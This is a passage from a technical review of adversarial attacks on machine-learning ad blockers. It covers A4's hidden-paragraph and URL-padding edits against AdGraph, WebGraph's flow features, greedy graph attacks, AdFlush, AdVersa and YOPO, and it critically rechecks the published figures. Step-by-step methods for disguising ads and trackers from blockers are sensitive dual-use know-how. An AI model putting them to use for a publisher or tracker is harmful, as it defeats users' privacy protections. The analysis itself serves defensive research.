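The correction is still only partial. The surrogate's new starting point includes the side effects of earlier edits, but its gradient doesn't predict the side effects of the next edits. The gradient can again point toward more nodes without more edges, and A4 detects the added edges only after it builds another page.

The loop also doesn't test whether the page works. Step 6 checks only the label, so whether the menu, the layout and the ad itself survive depends entirely on the rules in step 2 being right. A4 doesn't reapply its limits after step 5 either, so a side effect can push a feature beyond its limit. Zhu and colleagues describe their perturbations as "guaranteed" to satisfy the constraints of real pages. This is true in that each one comes from a page that a browser has rendered, but the page may still look wrong.

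### One round on the banner

The banner from the opening example shows how the published settings work. Its script tag has 5 siblings and a 200-character URL that contains the keyword `banner` and the dimensions `300x250` but no semicolon. Suppose the graph has 200 nodes when the browser makes the request, and the ranges in the dataset are 2,000 nodes, 20 siblings and 400 characters.

Each gradient step changes a scaled feature by 0.07. Flipping a yes/no feature takes eight steps in the same direction, because seven move it only 0.49 and eight move it 0.56. If A4 applied its rules after every step, the feature would go from 1 to 0.93, the validity rule would return it to 1, and the next step would start from the same place, so no yes/no feature could ever change. A4 therefore takes 15 steps before it applies the rules, which leaves some room for the gradient to change direction. Steps in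 opposite directions cancel, so if the value stays between 0 and 1, at least 12 of the 15 must go in the same direction to flip the feature.

Suppose the surrogate's gradient consistently points towards more nodes, fewer siblings, a shorter URL, a semicolon and no keyword, but for the ad dimensions it repeatedly points down twice and then up once.

| Feature | On the page | Scaled | After 15 steps | After rules and limits | Edit |
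|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the graph | 200 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.15 | Add 100 nodes |
| Siblings | 5 | 0.25 | −0.80 | 0.25 | None |
| URL length | 200 characters | 0.50 | −0.55 | 0.50 | None |
| Ad keyword in URL | yes | 1 | −0.05 | 0 | Replace `banner` |
| Ad dimensions in URL | yes | 1 | 0.65 | 1 | None |
| Semicolon in URL | no | 0 | 1.05 | 1 | Add a semicolon |

The node count could rise by 600 under the global limit (0.3 × 2,000) but only by 100 under the per-page limit (0.5 × 200), so it rises by 100. The sibling count and the URL length return to their original values because counts may not fall. The ad dimensions have changed by only 0.35 in total, so those changes stay.

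A4 now adds fifty hidden paragraphs to the page, each containing some text. AdGraph counts a paragraph and its text as separate nodes, so this supplies the 100 nodes. A4 also replaces `banner` in the URL with a six-letter string that AdGraph does not check for. The ad network's proxy will restore the original URL, so the ad server never receives the new string or the semicolon.

Two side effects are already certain. The semicolon makes the URL one character longer, which the surrogate treats as slightly more typical of an ad. The number of edges rises by more than 100, because AdGraph adds more than one edge for each new node. Other side effects depend on where the paragraphs go.

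### Where to put the new elements

A4 tries putting all the new nodes under a single existing element (centralised placement) and spreading them across many (distributed placement). Both placements give the same total number of nodes but affect average connectivity differently. Of the 19 features, average connectivity gives the forest the most information about whether a request is an ad.

Zhu and colleagues don't give the formula for average connectivity, but they mention that its denominator is the largest number of connections on any one node. A simple formula that fits this divides the average number of connections per node by that maximum. Counting only the edges between parents and children, the banner page has 200 nodes and 199 edges, or an average of 1.99 connections per node. If its most connected element has 20 connections, average connectivity is 1.99 / 20, or about 0.100.

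Suppose A4 puts all fifty paragraphs in a footer that had 4 connections. The footer now has 54, the most of any element on the page. The average number of connections stays almost the same, at 1.993, but the feature falls to 1.993 / 54, or about 0.037. If A4 instead puts one paragraph in each of fifty containers with fewer connections, the maximum stays at 20 and the feature stays at about 0.100. But this distributed placement may add a sibling beside the ad and a connection to the ad's parent, which the centralised placement in the footer doesn't.

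Neither placement is better in general. A large drop in connectivity may move the request across the boundary to "non-ad" or back to "ad", depending on the other features and the thresholds in the forest's trees. So A4 builds both pages and queries the forest about each. Over 20 rounds, it makes at most 40 queries for one ad request, so a query limit would be unlikely to stop the publisher.

If the forest still labels both versions of the banner page "ad", A4 starts another round and increases the step size by one step, apparently from 0.07 to 0.14. With the same pattern of two steps down and one up, the ad dimensions now go from 1 to 0.30, and the validity rule makes that 0. A4 will therefore replace `300x250` as well, and then build and test two more pages. (The pseudocode follows only one page per round, so it doesn't show which placement supplies the starting point for the next.)

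Zhu and colleagues also suggest making the new elements less obvious by varying their type instead of always using paragraphs, giving them random attributes, and nesting them in random arrangements. Nesting would change the side effects again, because a paragraph inside another new element adds no connection to the original container. But when Shin and colleagues ran A4, it added 547 elements to one page, all hidden paragraphs.

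### Pages with several ads

A4 searches for a perturbation one request at a time. Pages in Shin and colleagues' data averaged 8.6 ad and tracker requests, and a perturbation that hides one isn't designed to hide the others.

The URL features are easy to keep separate because each request has its own URL, but the structural features are harder. The number of nodes, the number of edges and the average connectivity belong to the whole page, so fifty paragraphs added for the banner also change the features of any ad that loads after them. Two ads in the same container share a parent and are each other's siblings. A publisher could run A4 on the ads in turn, starting each search from the page that the last one produced, but a later edit might expose an ad that an earlier edit had hidden.

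The page could also grow quickly, because the per-page limit would reset with each search. If eight searches each increased the node count by half, a page of 200 nodes would end up with more than 5,000. This is a worst case, since most searches may need far fewer nodes than the limit allows. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a page with several ads needs a joint search for changes that work for all of them, and leave that to future work.

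## What the A4 experiments show

Zhu and colleagues tested A4 on a December 3, 2020 crawl of the front pages of Alexa's top 10,000 sites, which yielded 503,526 requests from 8,121 sites. They set aside 50,000 requests for testing and trained an AdGraph forest on the rest. The forest reached a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.88, close to the original AdGraph's 0.891 and 0.866. They then ran A4 on 2,000 randomly chosen ad requests. It succeeded on 81.18% of them, meaning that the forest's label changed from "ad" to "non-ad" on the altered page.

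The sample's exact size and origin are unclear. One request in 2,000 is 0.05%, and 81.18% is not a multiple of that, so the rate must come from a slightly different number of requests, perhaps because some pages failed to render. Zhu and colleagues first say they picked the 2,000 requests in addition to the 50,000 test requests, which would place them in the forest's training data, but later describe them as part of the test set. If the forest had trained on them, it would probably have labeled them more confidently than unfamiliar ads, making A4's task a little harder. Neither problem is likely to change the result much.

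### A4 against three weaker attacks

Zhu and colleagues compared A4 with three simpler attacks. They ran each attack with all 19 features, with only the 8 that describe the URL, and with only the 11 that describe the page's structure.

| Attack | All features | URL only | Structure only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline 1: plain PGD | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Baseline 2: random changes, one round | 32.67% | 18.98% | 32.65% |
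| Baseline 3: A4 stopped after one round | 33.02% | 24.76% | 32.42% |
| A4, up to 20 rounds | 81.18% | 65.74% | 58.62% |
| A4 with a third of the training data | 73.06% | 55.91% | 53.78% |

Baseline 1, which lacks the rules for valid pages, never produced a page to test, so its score of zero doesn't show how well the forest resists PGD.

Baseline 2 replaces the gradient with random numbers. It still applies the rules, builds the page and checks the label once. The random changes were between −0.3 and 0.3 on the scaled features, too small to flip a yes/no feature, so this attack could only change counts and average connectivity. With the URL features alone, it could only lengthen the URL, and did so only about half the time because A4's rules cancel any decrease. It still evaded the forest on 18.98% of requests. Zhu and colleagues don't find such results surprising and cite research in which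 random noise lowered the accuracy of image classifiers by more than 30%.

Baseline 3 is A4 with a single round, so the full attack's 48-percentage-point advantage over it comes from repeating the loop. The gradient seems to have contributed very little in the first round. With all features, Baseline 3, which follows the gradient, had a success rate only 0.35 points higher than Baseline 2, which chooses at random. With structural features alone, Baseline 3 did slightly worse.

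Zhu and colleagues argue that A4 is more than trial and error because the gradient guides each new attempt, but they didn't give the random attack 20 rounds as well, so their results can't separate the effect of the gradient from that of repeated testing on real pages. A publisher who makes 20 random attempts will sometimes succeed where one attempt failed. If each attempt had an independent one-in-three chance, nearly every request would get through within 20 attempts. The attempts aren't independent, since some ads are harder to disguise than others, so the random attack's success rate over 20 rounds could be anywhere between 33% and nearly 100%. Until someone measures it, the results are much stronger evidence for repeated testing than for the gradient.

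The structure-only result is the most relevant to a publisher acting alone, because those edits are all in the publisher's own HTML and don't require the ad network to change the ad's URL. They evaded the forest 58.62% of the time. The URL edits worked somewhat better, at 65.74%, which fits with the forest's reliance on URLs. Average connectivity is the most informative of its 19 features, but the next four all describe the URL: its length, whether it contains special characters, whether its query names the page's own domain, and whether it contains ad keywords.

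A4 also benefited from having two ways to place new elements. In its successes with all features, both placements worked in 66.78% of cases, only the distributed one in 19.28%, and only the centralised one in 13.94%. If A4 had always spread its new elements across the page, it would therefore have lost at most about one success in seven, and perhaps fewer, because some of the requests for which only centralised placement worked might have evaded the forest in a later round.

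One objection to the grey-box assumption is that a real publisher would crawl the web on a different date and get different training data. Zhu and colleagues addressed this in the last row of the table by training the surrogate on a random-looking third of the forest's data, 151,175 requests. The success rate fell by less than ten points in every column, so the attacker doesn't need all of the data. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the smaller set came from the same crawl, and a crawl from a year later might differ in ways that a smaller sample does not.

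### From 60% to 81%

The *A4* preprint reported a success rate of 59.93%. The final version added 12 features but also changed much else, so the difference in success rate may not be due to those features.

| | Preprint, 2020 | Final version, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of crawl | September 2019 | December 2020 |
| Ads attacked | 1,430 from the top 500 sites | 2,000 from the top 10,000 sites |
| Forest's precision and recall | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.87 and 0.88 |
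| Features changed | 7 | 19 |
| Success after one round | 32.52% | 33.02% |
| Success with URL features alone | 37.10% | 65.74% |
| Success of the full attack | 59.93% | 81.18% |
| Average time per example | 5.8 minutes | 14.7 minutes |

The final version also corrects the surrogate during the attack and starts each round from the page it built in the previous one. Zhu and colleagues didn't run A4 without these additions, so we don't know how much each contributed. The two versions' one-round figures barely differ, even though the final version had nearly three times as many features to work with, so most of the improvement came from later rounds. This suggests that the changes to the loop were responsible, although the extra features could also be more useful once the first attempt has failed.

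In the final version of the paper, more than 80% of successful attacks needed five rounds or fewer, which means at most ten queries to the blocker. In the preprint, the share was over 90%.

Many of the successful edits would have made requests look more like ads to a person. In the preprint, the most common change in successful attacks was lengthening the URL, even though Iqbal and colleagues had found that ads tend to have longer URLs than other content. A4 also added ad dimensions such as `300x250` to URLs far more often than it removed them, which raised the share of URLs with such dimensions by 44 percentage points. The share with ad keywords fell by only 8 points.

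The *A4* preprint explains this as a gap between the forest's decision boundary and the real difference between ads and other content. Long URLs are a sign of an ad on average, but the forest may treat a particular combination of features differently, especially if few training examples had it. Extremely long URLs could be such a case. The largest addition was 32,937 characters, or 30% of the range in the data, so the longest URL in the crawl must have had roughly 110,000 characters. URLs of that length are often data URLs, which contain a whole file, such as a small image, and are never sent to a server. If most of the very long URLs in the training data were data URLs for harmless images, the forest would have learned that very long URLs aren't ads. This is a guess, but it would explain why padding worked so well.

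### URLs longer than servers have to accept

The successful attacks in the preprint added an average of 21,165 characters to a URL's query, so the ad network's server has to accept them all.

*HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the current standard for web requests, also called RFC 9110, recommends that browsers and servers support URLs of at least 8,000 octets (an octet is eight bits, enough for one ordinary URL character). This is a minimum, so servers may accept longer URLs (the wording is reproduced in Varnish Cache's *rfc9110 Varnish source references*). A server refuses a URL that exceeds its limit with the error described in MDN's *414 URI Too Long*.

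The average alone doesn't tell us how many of the altered URLs were too long, but we can put a lower bound on it. Let $p$ be the share of successful attacks that added more than 8,000 characters. None added more than 32,937, so the average can't be higher than it would be if every attack in that group had added the maximum and every other attack had added exactly 8,000:

$$21{,}165 \le 32{,}937\,p + 8{,}000\,(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \ge \frac{13{,}165}{24{,}937} \approx 0.53$$

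At least 453 of the 857 successes therefore had URLs longer than the recommended minimum limit of 8,000 characters. If every ad server had enforced that limit, at most 404 of the 1,430 attacks would have delivered an ad, a success rate of about 28%. A4 might have done better if it had searched with that limit in place, because it stops at the first change that works, and a shorter URL might have worked too.

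This is a serious problem for the preprint, because its attack was supposed to require no changes from the ad network. The final version already requires the ad network to run a reverse proxy, which the network could also configure to accept long URLs. Padding the URL fragment instead, as YOPO does, would avoid the problem.

Zhu and colleagues don't give URL lengths for the final version, but its URLs seem to have stayed long. Changing only the URL features made pages 17.97% larger on average, though that attack adds no elements. On an HTML file of 100,000 characters, that would be about 18,000 characters of extra URL. The limit of 50% per page, if A4 had applied it, would have allowed a 200-character URL to grow by only 100 characters. The editing software may have caused some of the increase, since a parser can change a file's size when it writes the page back out, but it would have to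 account for nearly all of the increase for the figure to be consistent with the limit.

### More nodes than the limit allows

The figures for added elements raise a similar problem. With all 19 features, A4's successful attacks increased the number of DOM nodes by a mean of 49.00% and a median of 5.41%. Zhu and colleagues say these additions obeyed the 50% limit.

The successful pages can't all have stayed within the 50% limit if the limit and the reported percentages refer to the same quantity. Half of the pages gained no more than 5.41%, so even if the other half had all gained the full 50%, the mean would have been only about 28%, which is lower than the reported mean. With structural features alone, the mean was 55.21%, above the limit. Zhu and colleagues also write that A4 needed less than 50% more nodes over 70% of the time, so more than a quarter of the successes could have exceeded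 the limit.

The percentages may use a smaller base than the limit does. The limit applies to AdGraph's graph at the moment of the request, which includes scripts and network resources as well as page elements. If the percentages compare the new nodes only with the elements in the original HTML, 50% of the graph could be more than 50% of the page. The limits on separate features may also have added up. A4 limits the node count, the sibling count and the parent's connections independently, so it might have inserted some elements to raise the node count and more to raise the other two.

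The simplest explanation is that the code never applied a per-page limit. If the code followed the faulty formula printed in the final version, a small page could triple in size, and a few such pages would raise the mean far above the median. The URL lengths also support this explanation. Zhu and colleagues have released their code and data, so someone could check it.

The median is a better guide than the mean to what a typical page needed. At the median, a page with 1,000 nodes would have gained 54, all invisible to the visitor. The pages that grew the most relative to their size are a problem mainly for stealth, because a blocker or a list maintainer could hardly overlook a page with more hidden elements than visible ones.

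### Computing time, page size and load time

A4 took 882 seconds (14.7 minutes) on average to find a successful example, using one core of a server processor. Shin and colleagues later measured a similar average of 13.91 minutes. At A4's average, a page with eight ads in its HTML would need about two hours if the searches ran one after another. The publisher can run them in parallel unless each has to start from the page that the previous one produced. Zhu and colleagues consider the time acceptable because the publisher spends it only once, but the publisher would have to repeat the searches if the page or the blocker changed.

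Visitors bear the other costs each time they load the page.

| Features changed | File size, mean | File size, median | Load time, mean | Load time, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | +27.64% | +18.59% | +19.20% | +1.83% |
| URL only | +17.97% | +12.78% | +10.85% | −1.71% |
| Structure only | +14.32% | +8.85% | +3.16% | −6.01% |

The abstract gives the overhead as less than 20%, which matches the load times but not the file sizes.

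The load times are hard to interpret. According to the medians, the typical page loaded 6% faster after A4 added hidden paragraphs, and for Baseline 3 the mean load time fell by 16.61%. Extra content can't make a page load faster, so ordinary variation in network speed must have been at least as large as the effect Zhu and colleagues were trying to measure. The preprint has a cleaner test, though only of one page. Over 100 loads with 39 extra nodes, the Indonesian news site kompas.com took an average of 0.23 seconds longer than its original 20.9 seconds, a delay of about 1%, which is too small to bother users.

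### What four students saw

To check for breakage, Zhu and colleagues drew 100 altered pages at random from A4's successes with all features. Four students browsed the original and altered versions of each page and recorded any differences. They found none on 92 pages. The other 8, including gamepedia.com, had minor, mostly cosmetic damage that didn't stop visitors from doing what they came to do. No page had major damage, and none failed to open.

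Finding no major damage in a sample of 100 pages is compatible, at 95% confidence, with A4 seriously breaking up to about 3% of all pages. If A4 broke a share $q$ of all pages, the chance of seeing no such page in the sample would be $(1-q)^{100}$, which falls to 5% when $q$ is about 3%. A similar calculation puts the true rate of minor damage between about 4% and 15%.

The students looked only for damage that appeared on the altered page and not on the original. They needed this comparison because some of the saved pages had stopped working properly by the time anyone inspected them. However, it could have hidden some of A4's effects. For example, if a menu no longer opens on either version, nobody can tell whether the extra elements would have broken it.

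Zhu and colleagues also report no test of the reverse proxy that the altered URLs depend on, and they don't say whether the students checked that the ads appeared. The experiments therefore show that the forest would have let the altered requests through and that the pages mostly looked right, but not that an ad with an altered URL would have loaded. This uncertainty is much smaller for the structure-only attack, because it leaves the URLs unchanged.

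### From requests to ads

The 81.18% success rate applies only to static requests, which make up about 60% of the ad requests that AdGraph detected. If AdGraph still blocks the other 40%, A4 gets about 49% of all detected ad requests past it, or about 35% if the publisher can change only the page's structure.

Zhu and colleagues propose extensions for the other 40%, but give an estimate for only one, a script that alters URLs as the page loads. They expect it to evade AdGraph about 65% of the time. That figure comes from the offline attack, which could test each URL on the forest and try again up to 19 times. A script running in a visitor's browser couldn't do those tests unless it carried a copy of the blocker's model, so the one-round result of 24.76% may be a more realistic estimate.

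Each example also protects just one request. Suppose a page has five ads in its HTML and A4 has an 81% chance of getting each one past the blocker. Even if the edits for one ad never exposed another, all five would get through only about 35% of the time. A publisher would still earn money from the ads that got through, so this matters less to a site that wants revenue than to one that wants its pages to look as designed. Zhu and colleagues intend to try more features and more ways of placing new elements, both of which could raise the success rate.

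The experiments tested the forest without any defences. Zhu and colleagues mention retraining on adversarial examples and detecting them as possible defences, but tested neither. They also didn't test the obvious defence of ignoring hidden elements when building the graph. A publisher could defeat a search for the `hidden` attribute by hiding the additions through the site's style sheets. But AdGraph runs inside the browser, which has to work out which elements are visible to draw the page. A version that waited for this information could leave invisible elements out of its counts, however the publisher had hidden them. It might have to delay some requests, and it would lose what it had learned from menus and dialogs that ordinary pages keep hidden until someone clicks. It would also still be vulnerable to changes in the URL.

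## Ad blockers built on features that are hard to change

A publisher can easily pad a URL or add hidden paragraphs to a page, and A4 evaded AdGraph largely with edits like these. A blocker's designer can respond by training the classifier only on features that are hard to change. The easy edits should then have little effect on the label.

Iqbal and colleagues partly followed this reasoning when they combined several kinds of evidence in AdGraph and expected its structural features to resist tampering. They pointed out that a blocker that judges scripts one at a time misses a tracker that splits its work among several scripts, each doing too little to look suspicious, and uses a last script to combine and send the results. They claimed that the 2018 version of AdGraph was "fairly robust" against obfuscation by publishers and advertisers. But a classifier with many kinds of features can still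 rely mostly on the ones that are easiest to change.

### AdGraph with altered URLs

In *WEBGRAPH*, Siby, Iqbal and colleagues (2022), including two of AdGraph's designers, rebuilt AdGraph's graph in Firefox with a research crawler and collected data from 10,000 sites. Their copy of the classifier had a precision of 88.91% and a recall of 92.14%. They then altered the URLs of ads and trackers it had caught, giving them random new domains or subdomains and changing the number, names or values of their query parameters.

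These random changes got 60,270 of the 691,602 altered URLs (8.72%) past the classifier. Siby and colleagues then let the attacker use a subdomain of the publisher's site, which a DNS alias makes possible, and the success rate rose to 96.62%. On about half of the pages, every altered URL got through. Two features explain most of the difference: whether the URL belongs to a third party, and whether its domain is a subdomain of the site. These two and URL length were the classifier's three most informative features.

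Neither rate is a firm limit on what an attacker could do. The 8.72% comes from random changes made without feedback, while A4, which could test each attempt and try again, evaded its own copy of AdGraph 65.74% of the time by changing URL features alone. The 96.62% applies only if the blocker doesn't check what the alias points to. Siby and colleagues also altered URLs in recorded data, so they didn't check whether an ad server would still answer a request with random parameters.

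### Following an identifier through the page

WebGraph, their replacement for AdGraph, uses no content features at all. It adds features that describe how information about the visitor moves between the browser's storage, the page's scripts and outside servers. A common example of such a flow is cookie syncing, in which two trackers match their records of the same person. Suppose tracker B has already stored the cookie `user1` in the visitor's browser, and the page contains a script from tracker A:

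1. A's script adds an invisible image whose URL belongs to B.
2. The browser requests the image and automatically sends B's cookie along.
3. B's server redirects the browser to a URL on A's server, with `user1` written into it.
4. A's server returns a tiny image and sets its own cookie, `userA`.

A can now match its `userA` to B's `user1`. AdGraph records the script, the image element and the first request, but not the redirect or the cookies. WebGraph adds a node for each stored value and connects it to the scripts and requests that read or write the value. It also connects each redirect to the next, and connects requests that carry the same stored value. It recognises a value even after it has been base64-encoded or hashed with MD5 or SHA-1.

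From this graph WebGraph computes three groups of flow features:

- Storage features count how often a script or request reads or writes cookies and local storage, another place where sites keep data in the browser.
- Network features count requests and redirects, and record how deep in a chain of redirects a request sits.
- Sharing features describe the connections between scripts and requests that use the same stored value.

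In the crawl, ads and trackers received a cookie value in a request URL 589,218 times, against 89,564 times for other content.

Siby and colleagues argue that a tracker can't work without these flows. To recognise a visitor on the next page, it has to store an identifier, which it can do only by calling functions that the browser can watch. To combine its records with those of other companies, it has to send those companies the identifier. This exchange is built into ad auctions. A tracker can rename a file without changing how it works, but if it stopped storing and sharing identifiers, it would lose the information it is meant to collect.

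The argument is strong for tracking with cookies but weaker elsewhere. Some trackers recognise a browser by its settings and hardware without storing anything, and Siby and colleagues acknowledge that WebGraph doesn't monitor the functions involved. Companies can also exchange records between their servers, which can't be observed from the browser. Ads don't have to track anyone, either. The banner on the news site could show a picture based on the article's topic, without using cookies. Siby and colleagues say that ads and trackers almost always go together. That may be true today, but an ad network whose tracking ads were blocked would have a reason to separate them.

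### The price in accuracy

| Classifier | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdGraph, structure and content | 92.33% | 88.91% | 92.14% |
| AdGraph, structure only | 80.22% | 71.85% | 82.44% |
| WebGraph, structure, flow and content | 94.32% | 92.24% | 94.14% |
| WebGraph, structure and flow | 86.93% | 80.57% | 90.01% |
| WebGraph, structure only | 82.62% | 75.67% | 85.09% |

Siby and colleagues recommend the version in the fourth row. They describe its accuracy as comparable to AdGraph's, which is fair for recall but generous for precision. About 19% of the requests that WebGraph blocks are harmless, compared with about 11% for AdGraph. That many false alarms would break a lot of pages in a browser. They matter less for writing filter-list rules offline, the use Siby and colleagues have in mind, because a person could check the rules before anyone uses them.

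Against the same URL changes, including the use of the publisher's subdomains, WebGraph let through 8.34% of requests. All 560 resources from the tracking domain mylivesignature.com got past AdGraph, and none got past WebGraph. Much of this improvement follows from the design, since changing URLs has little effect on a classifier that ignores them. The rate isn't zero because altering a query string can remove a shared identifier. The improvement is also specific to an attacker who can use the publisher's subdomains. AdGraph's rate was already 8.72% when the attacker couldn't use them.

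Siby and colleagues also argue that WebGraph could update its rules daily, because they could load and classify 10,000 sites in about 17 hours with seven crawls running in parallel. An ad network would then have to change its pages more than once a day to stay ahead. Daily updates help against a network that keeps changing its addresses, but not when the classifier labels an ad "non-ad", because WebGraph then never writes a rule for it.

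### Changing the graph itself

In the 2021 preprint of *WEBGRAPH*, Siby and colleagues describe a tougher test, in which the attacker can also change the structure and the flows. The attacker is one outside company on the page, without help from the publisher or other companies. It can query the classifier as often as it likes but sees only the labels. It has already altered its URLs, and it can now add resources such as images and scripts, replace a chain of redirects with separate requests sent by scripts, or encode identifiers so that WebGraph no longer recognises them.

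The search is greedy, meaning that it always takes the best next step without planning ahead:

1. It tries a change at each of the attacker's nodes in turn.
2. After each trial, it recomputes the features and labels everything on the page again.
3. It subtracts the number of harmless nodes that now look like ads from the number of the attacker's ads that now look harmless, and keeps the change with the best result.
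4. It repeats this until the graph has grown by 20%.

Siby and colleagues ran the attack on 100 pages with at most 250 nodes each. On each page, they treated the company with the most detected ads and trackers (about six on average) as the attacker. The attack hid an average of 38.6% of these ads and trackers at 5% growth and 52.48% at 20% growth. On 13 pages, it hid all of them without affecting anything else. The search took a median of 29 minutes per page.

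On 45 of the 100 pages, the attack made at least one harmless node look like an ad. On the average page, 3.88% of harmless nodes were mislabeled this way, and on the worst page, 83% were. For one company, `assets.wogaa.sg`, the attack hid three of the five nodes it was meant to hide, but it also made seven harmless nodes look like ads, including three of the company's own. To see how such mistakes would affect visitors, two reviewers opened the 21 affected pages that still served the same files and blocked the newly mislabeled files. Three pages lost a main function such as login or search, and two lost a minor one.

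Siby and colleagues conclude that the attack has only limited success, which seems too favourable to WebGraph. The "around 8%" in their abstract covers only URL changes, whereas this attacker hid about half of its ads from WebGraph, and on most pages did so without harming anything.

However, the attack changes WebGraph's graph directly and nobody built the altered pages, so some edits may be impossible to carry out or may have side effects that the simulation leaves out. Replacing redirects and encoding identifiers would require the companies that exchange them to agree on a new method. Those two changes were still the most effective. On the 67 pages where the attacker could use them, they hid more ads than additions did and harmed fewer harmless nodes.

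Siby and colleagues also compared WebGraph with a version of AdGraph that had only structural features, using an attacker that could only add resources. The attacker hid more than half of its ads on 44 pages with AdGraph and on 30 with WebGraph. But the attack also caused harmless nodes to be mislabeled on more pages with AdGraph (66, compared with 47 for WebGraph), so the researchers didn't conclude that either system was better.

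### Flows that stay but no longer stand out

A classifier that uses flow features compares counts with thresholds. The argument for these features is that a tracker can't remove its flows, but an attacker who can't lower a count can often raise it.

A hypothetical decision tree might label a script that shares an identifier "ad" if it sends fewer than ten requests and "non-ad" if it sends ten or more. Such a tree could arise because a site's own application code also shares identifiers and tends to send many requests. A tracker that sends three requests could then add seven useless ones and be labeled "non-ad", while still storing and sharing the identifier as before.

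| Feature | Can the attacker lower it? | Can the attacker raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads and writes of cookies and local storage | Not to zero, unless the tracker moves them to other scripts or uses storage that WebGraph doesn't watch | Yes, with a line of code for each |
| Requests sent by a script | Only by dividing them among several scripts | Yes, with useless requests |
| Depth in a redirect chain | Yes, by sending separate requests instead | Yes, with extra redirects |
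| Connections through a shared identifier | Yes, by encrypting the identifier | Yes, by sending the value in more requests |
| Nodes and edges on the page | Only by deleting content | Yes, by having a script add elements |
| Average connectivity | Yes, depending on where new elements go | Yes, depending on where new elements go |

The counts of storage actions, requests, nodes and edges are therefore protected only against decreases. The redirect and sharing features are less protected than the argument about necessary flows suggests, because the tracker can receive the information it needs in a form that WebGraph doesn't recognise. Siby and colleagues regard this as a limit of their implementation, which could be extended to monitor more functions and recognise more encodings. According to work they cite, tracking every piece of information exactly would slow scripts by a factor of 100 to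 1,000.

Raising a count too far can also expose a tracker, because only ads and trackers in the WebGraph data wrote more than 54 stored values or received more than seven redirects. But two of WebGraph's five most informative features are the numbers of nodes and edges on the whole page, which the A4 experiments had already shown to be easy to inflate.

To keep attackers from benefiting when they add things such as useless cookie reads, a designer could require that a higher count never make a request look less like an ad. WebGraph's classifier follows AdGraph's design, which has no such rule. Adding one would reduce accuracy wherever a high count really is a sign of harmless content.

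### Fewer features and harder ones

*AdFlush* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 883 candidate features and kept 27, chosen for how well they predict the label rather than for how hard they are to change. The 27 include content features like those WebGraph dropped, as well as features taken from script syntax. On 10,000 sites, AdFlush reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.98.

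AdFlush's robustness test used random URL changes and script obfuscation, which rewrites code to make it hard to read without changing what it does. The F1 score stayed between 0.89 and 0.98. If precision stayed at 0.98 and all the loss was in recall, an F1 score of 0.89 would mean a recall of about 0.82, so the blocker would miss nearly one ad in five instead of one in fifty. The test also didn't include changes chosen to exploit the classifier's weak points. YOPO, which searches for such changes, later evaded both AdFlush and WebGraph.

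Much the same group then built *AdVersa* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which aims to make the features impossible to reverse. It passes each URL and script through a neural network that turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. Of the initial 536 features, 256 come from URL embeddings, 256 from code embeddings, and 24 are hand-made features from earlier blockers. The group then cut the set to 205. Nobody has a reliable way to turn a chosen embedding back into a working URL or script, so an attacker who calculates the ideal embedding can't reliably produce a URL or script that matches it.

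This defence relies on the inverse feature-mapping problem, so it is vulnerable to problem-driven attacks. An attacker can change the URL directly, compute the new embedding and check the label. AdVersa runs on the user's own device, so nothing limits the number of attempts. Some of the numbers in the embeddings also have a simple meaning. For example, the most influential number in the URL embeddings tends to rise with the length of the URL, which anyone can change.

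Lim and colleagues tested AdVersa by running YOPO's search on the features, without building any pages. In the main test, they assumed that the attacker couldn't change the URL or code embeddings. This assumption favours the defender, though they call it conservative for code because their attempts to alter scripts either broke the trackers or failed to evade AdVersa. The code embeddings come from a small model of a type that usually assigns each word a fixed list of numbers and averages those lists, so adding comments or unused code might change the embedding without breaking the script. The code embeddings also contribute very little to ordinary detection, since removing them lowers the F1 score from 98.23% to 98.03%, compared with 81.89% when the URL embeddings are removed.

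The reported success rate of the attack was at most 23.64%, or 24.66% when the attacker could change URL embeddings too. For AdFlush the highest rate was 32.21%. These rates seem to understate how many ads got through. In one of the strongest attacks on AdVersa, with a reported success rate of 23.58%, recall fell by 67.17 points, from 98.25% to about 31%. The blocker was therefore missing about 69% of ads. The two figures agree if the success rate counts mistakes among all requests, harmless ones included. AdVersa's accuracy, precision and recall together imply that about 34% of the test requests were ads or trackers, and

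$$0.69 \times 0.34 \approx 0.235$$

The same calculation reproduces the results of this attack at two smaller budgets. On this reading, the attack hid more than two thirds of the ads from AdVersa, but AdVersa is still more robust than AdFlush, whose recall fell to about 5% in the corresponding test.

### How researchers test claims of robustness

Few designers say clearly what their attacker can do. In their review, Rieder and colleagues name only five tracker-detection studies with an explicit threat model, the earliest from 2022. Only WebGraph's model focuses on evading the detector, while the others deal with matters such as particular tracking techniques or broken pages. Tests of evasion have become more common, but the reviewers found no study of attacks on detectors in live use and no shared set of attacks for comparing detectors. Among the evasion techniques they list, splitting identifiers,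 shortening chains of requests and spreading a tracker's work over several scripts could all weaken flow features.

Rieder and colleagues also reran seven published detectors, including AdFlush, on unaltered data and got accuracy close to the original results. They didn't repeat any robustness tests. For most of the papers in the review, they couldn't have repeated even the accuracy tests, because the code or data was incomplete.

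Robustness results are harder to compare because researchers often attack their own copies of each other's systems. Lim and colleagues report that the copy of WebGraph used to test YOPO included content features that Siby and colleagues had deliberately removed, and that the copy of AdFlush used a different type of classifier with default settings. They blame these errors for the gap between YOPO's success rate of up to 61% against AdFlush and the maximum of 32% in their own test. The copies may well have been easier to evade, but if the 32% is a share of all requests, the attack in Lim and colleagues' test hid nearly every ad, and the gap may come largely from how the two groups calculated the success rate.

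## One change that works on many pages

A4 starts a new search for every ad request. This is practical for a publisher with a few important pages, but not for an ad network that serves thousands of sites. At 13.91 minutes per request and 8.60 requests per page, running A4 sequentially on every ad and tracker in the 7,907 pages that Shin and colleagues crawled would take about 1.8 years.

YOPO, short for You Only Perturb Once, computes one universal perturbation and applies it to every ad request the attacker wants to protect. The overlay that hid ads from a screenshot classifier was also universal, but it changed only pixels, which are all the same kind of number. The classifiers YOPO attacks use counts, yes/no values and categories, and the attacker has to turn each change into HTML.

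### What the attacker knows

Shin and colleagues assume that the attacker can query the blocker without limit but sees only its labels, and doesn't know its learning algorithm or training data. They call this black-box access. But the attacker also computes exactly the features that the blocker uses, for instance by running AdGraph's modified browser, so Lim and colleagues' term, "grey-box", seems more accurate.

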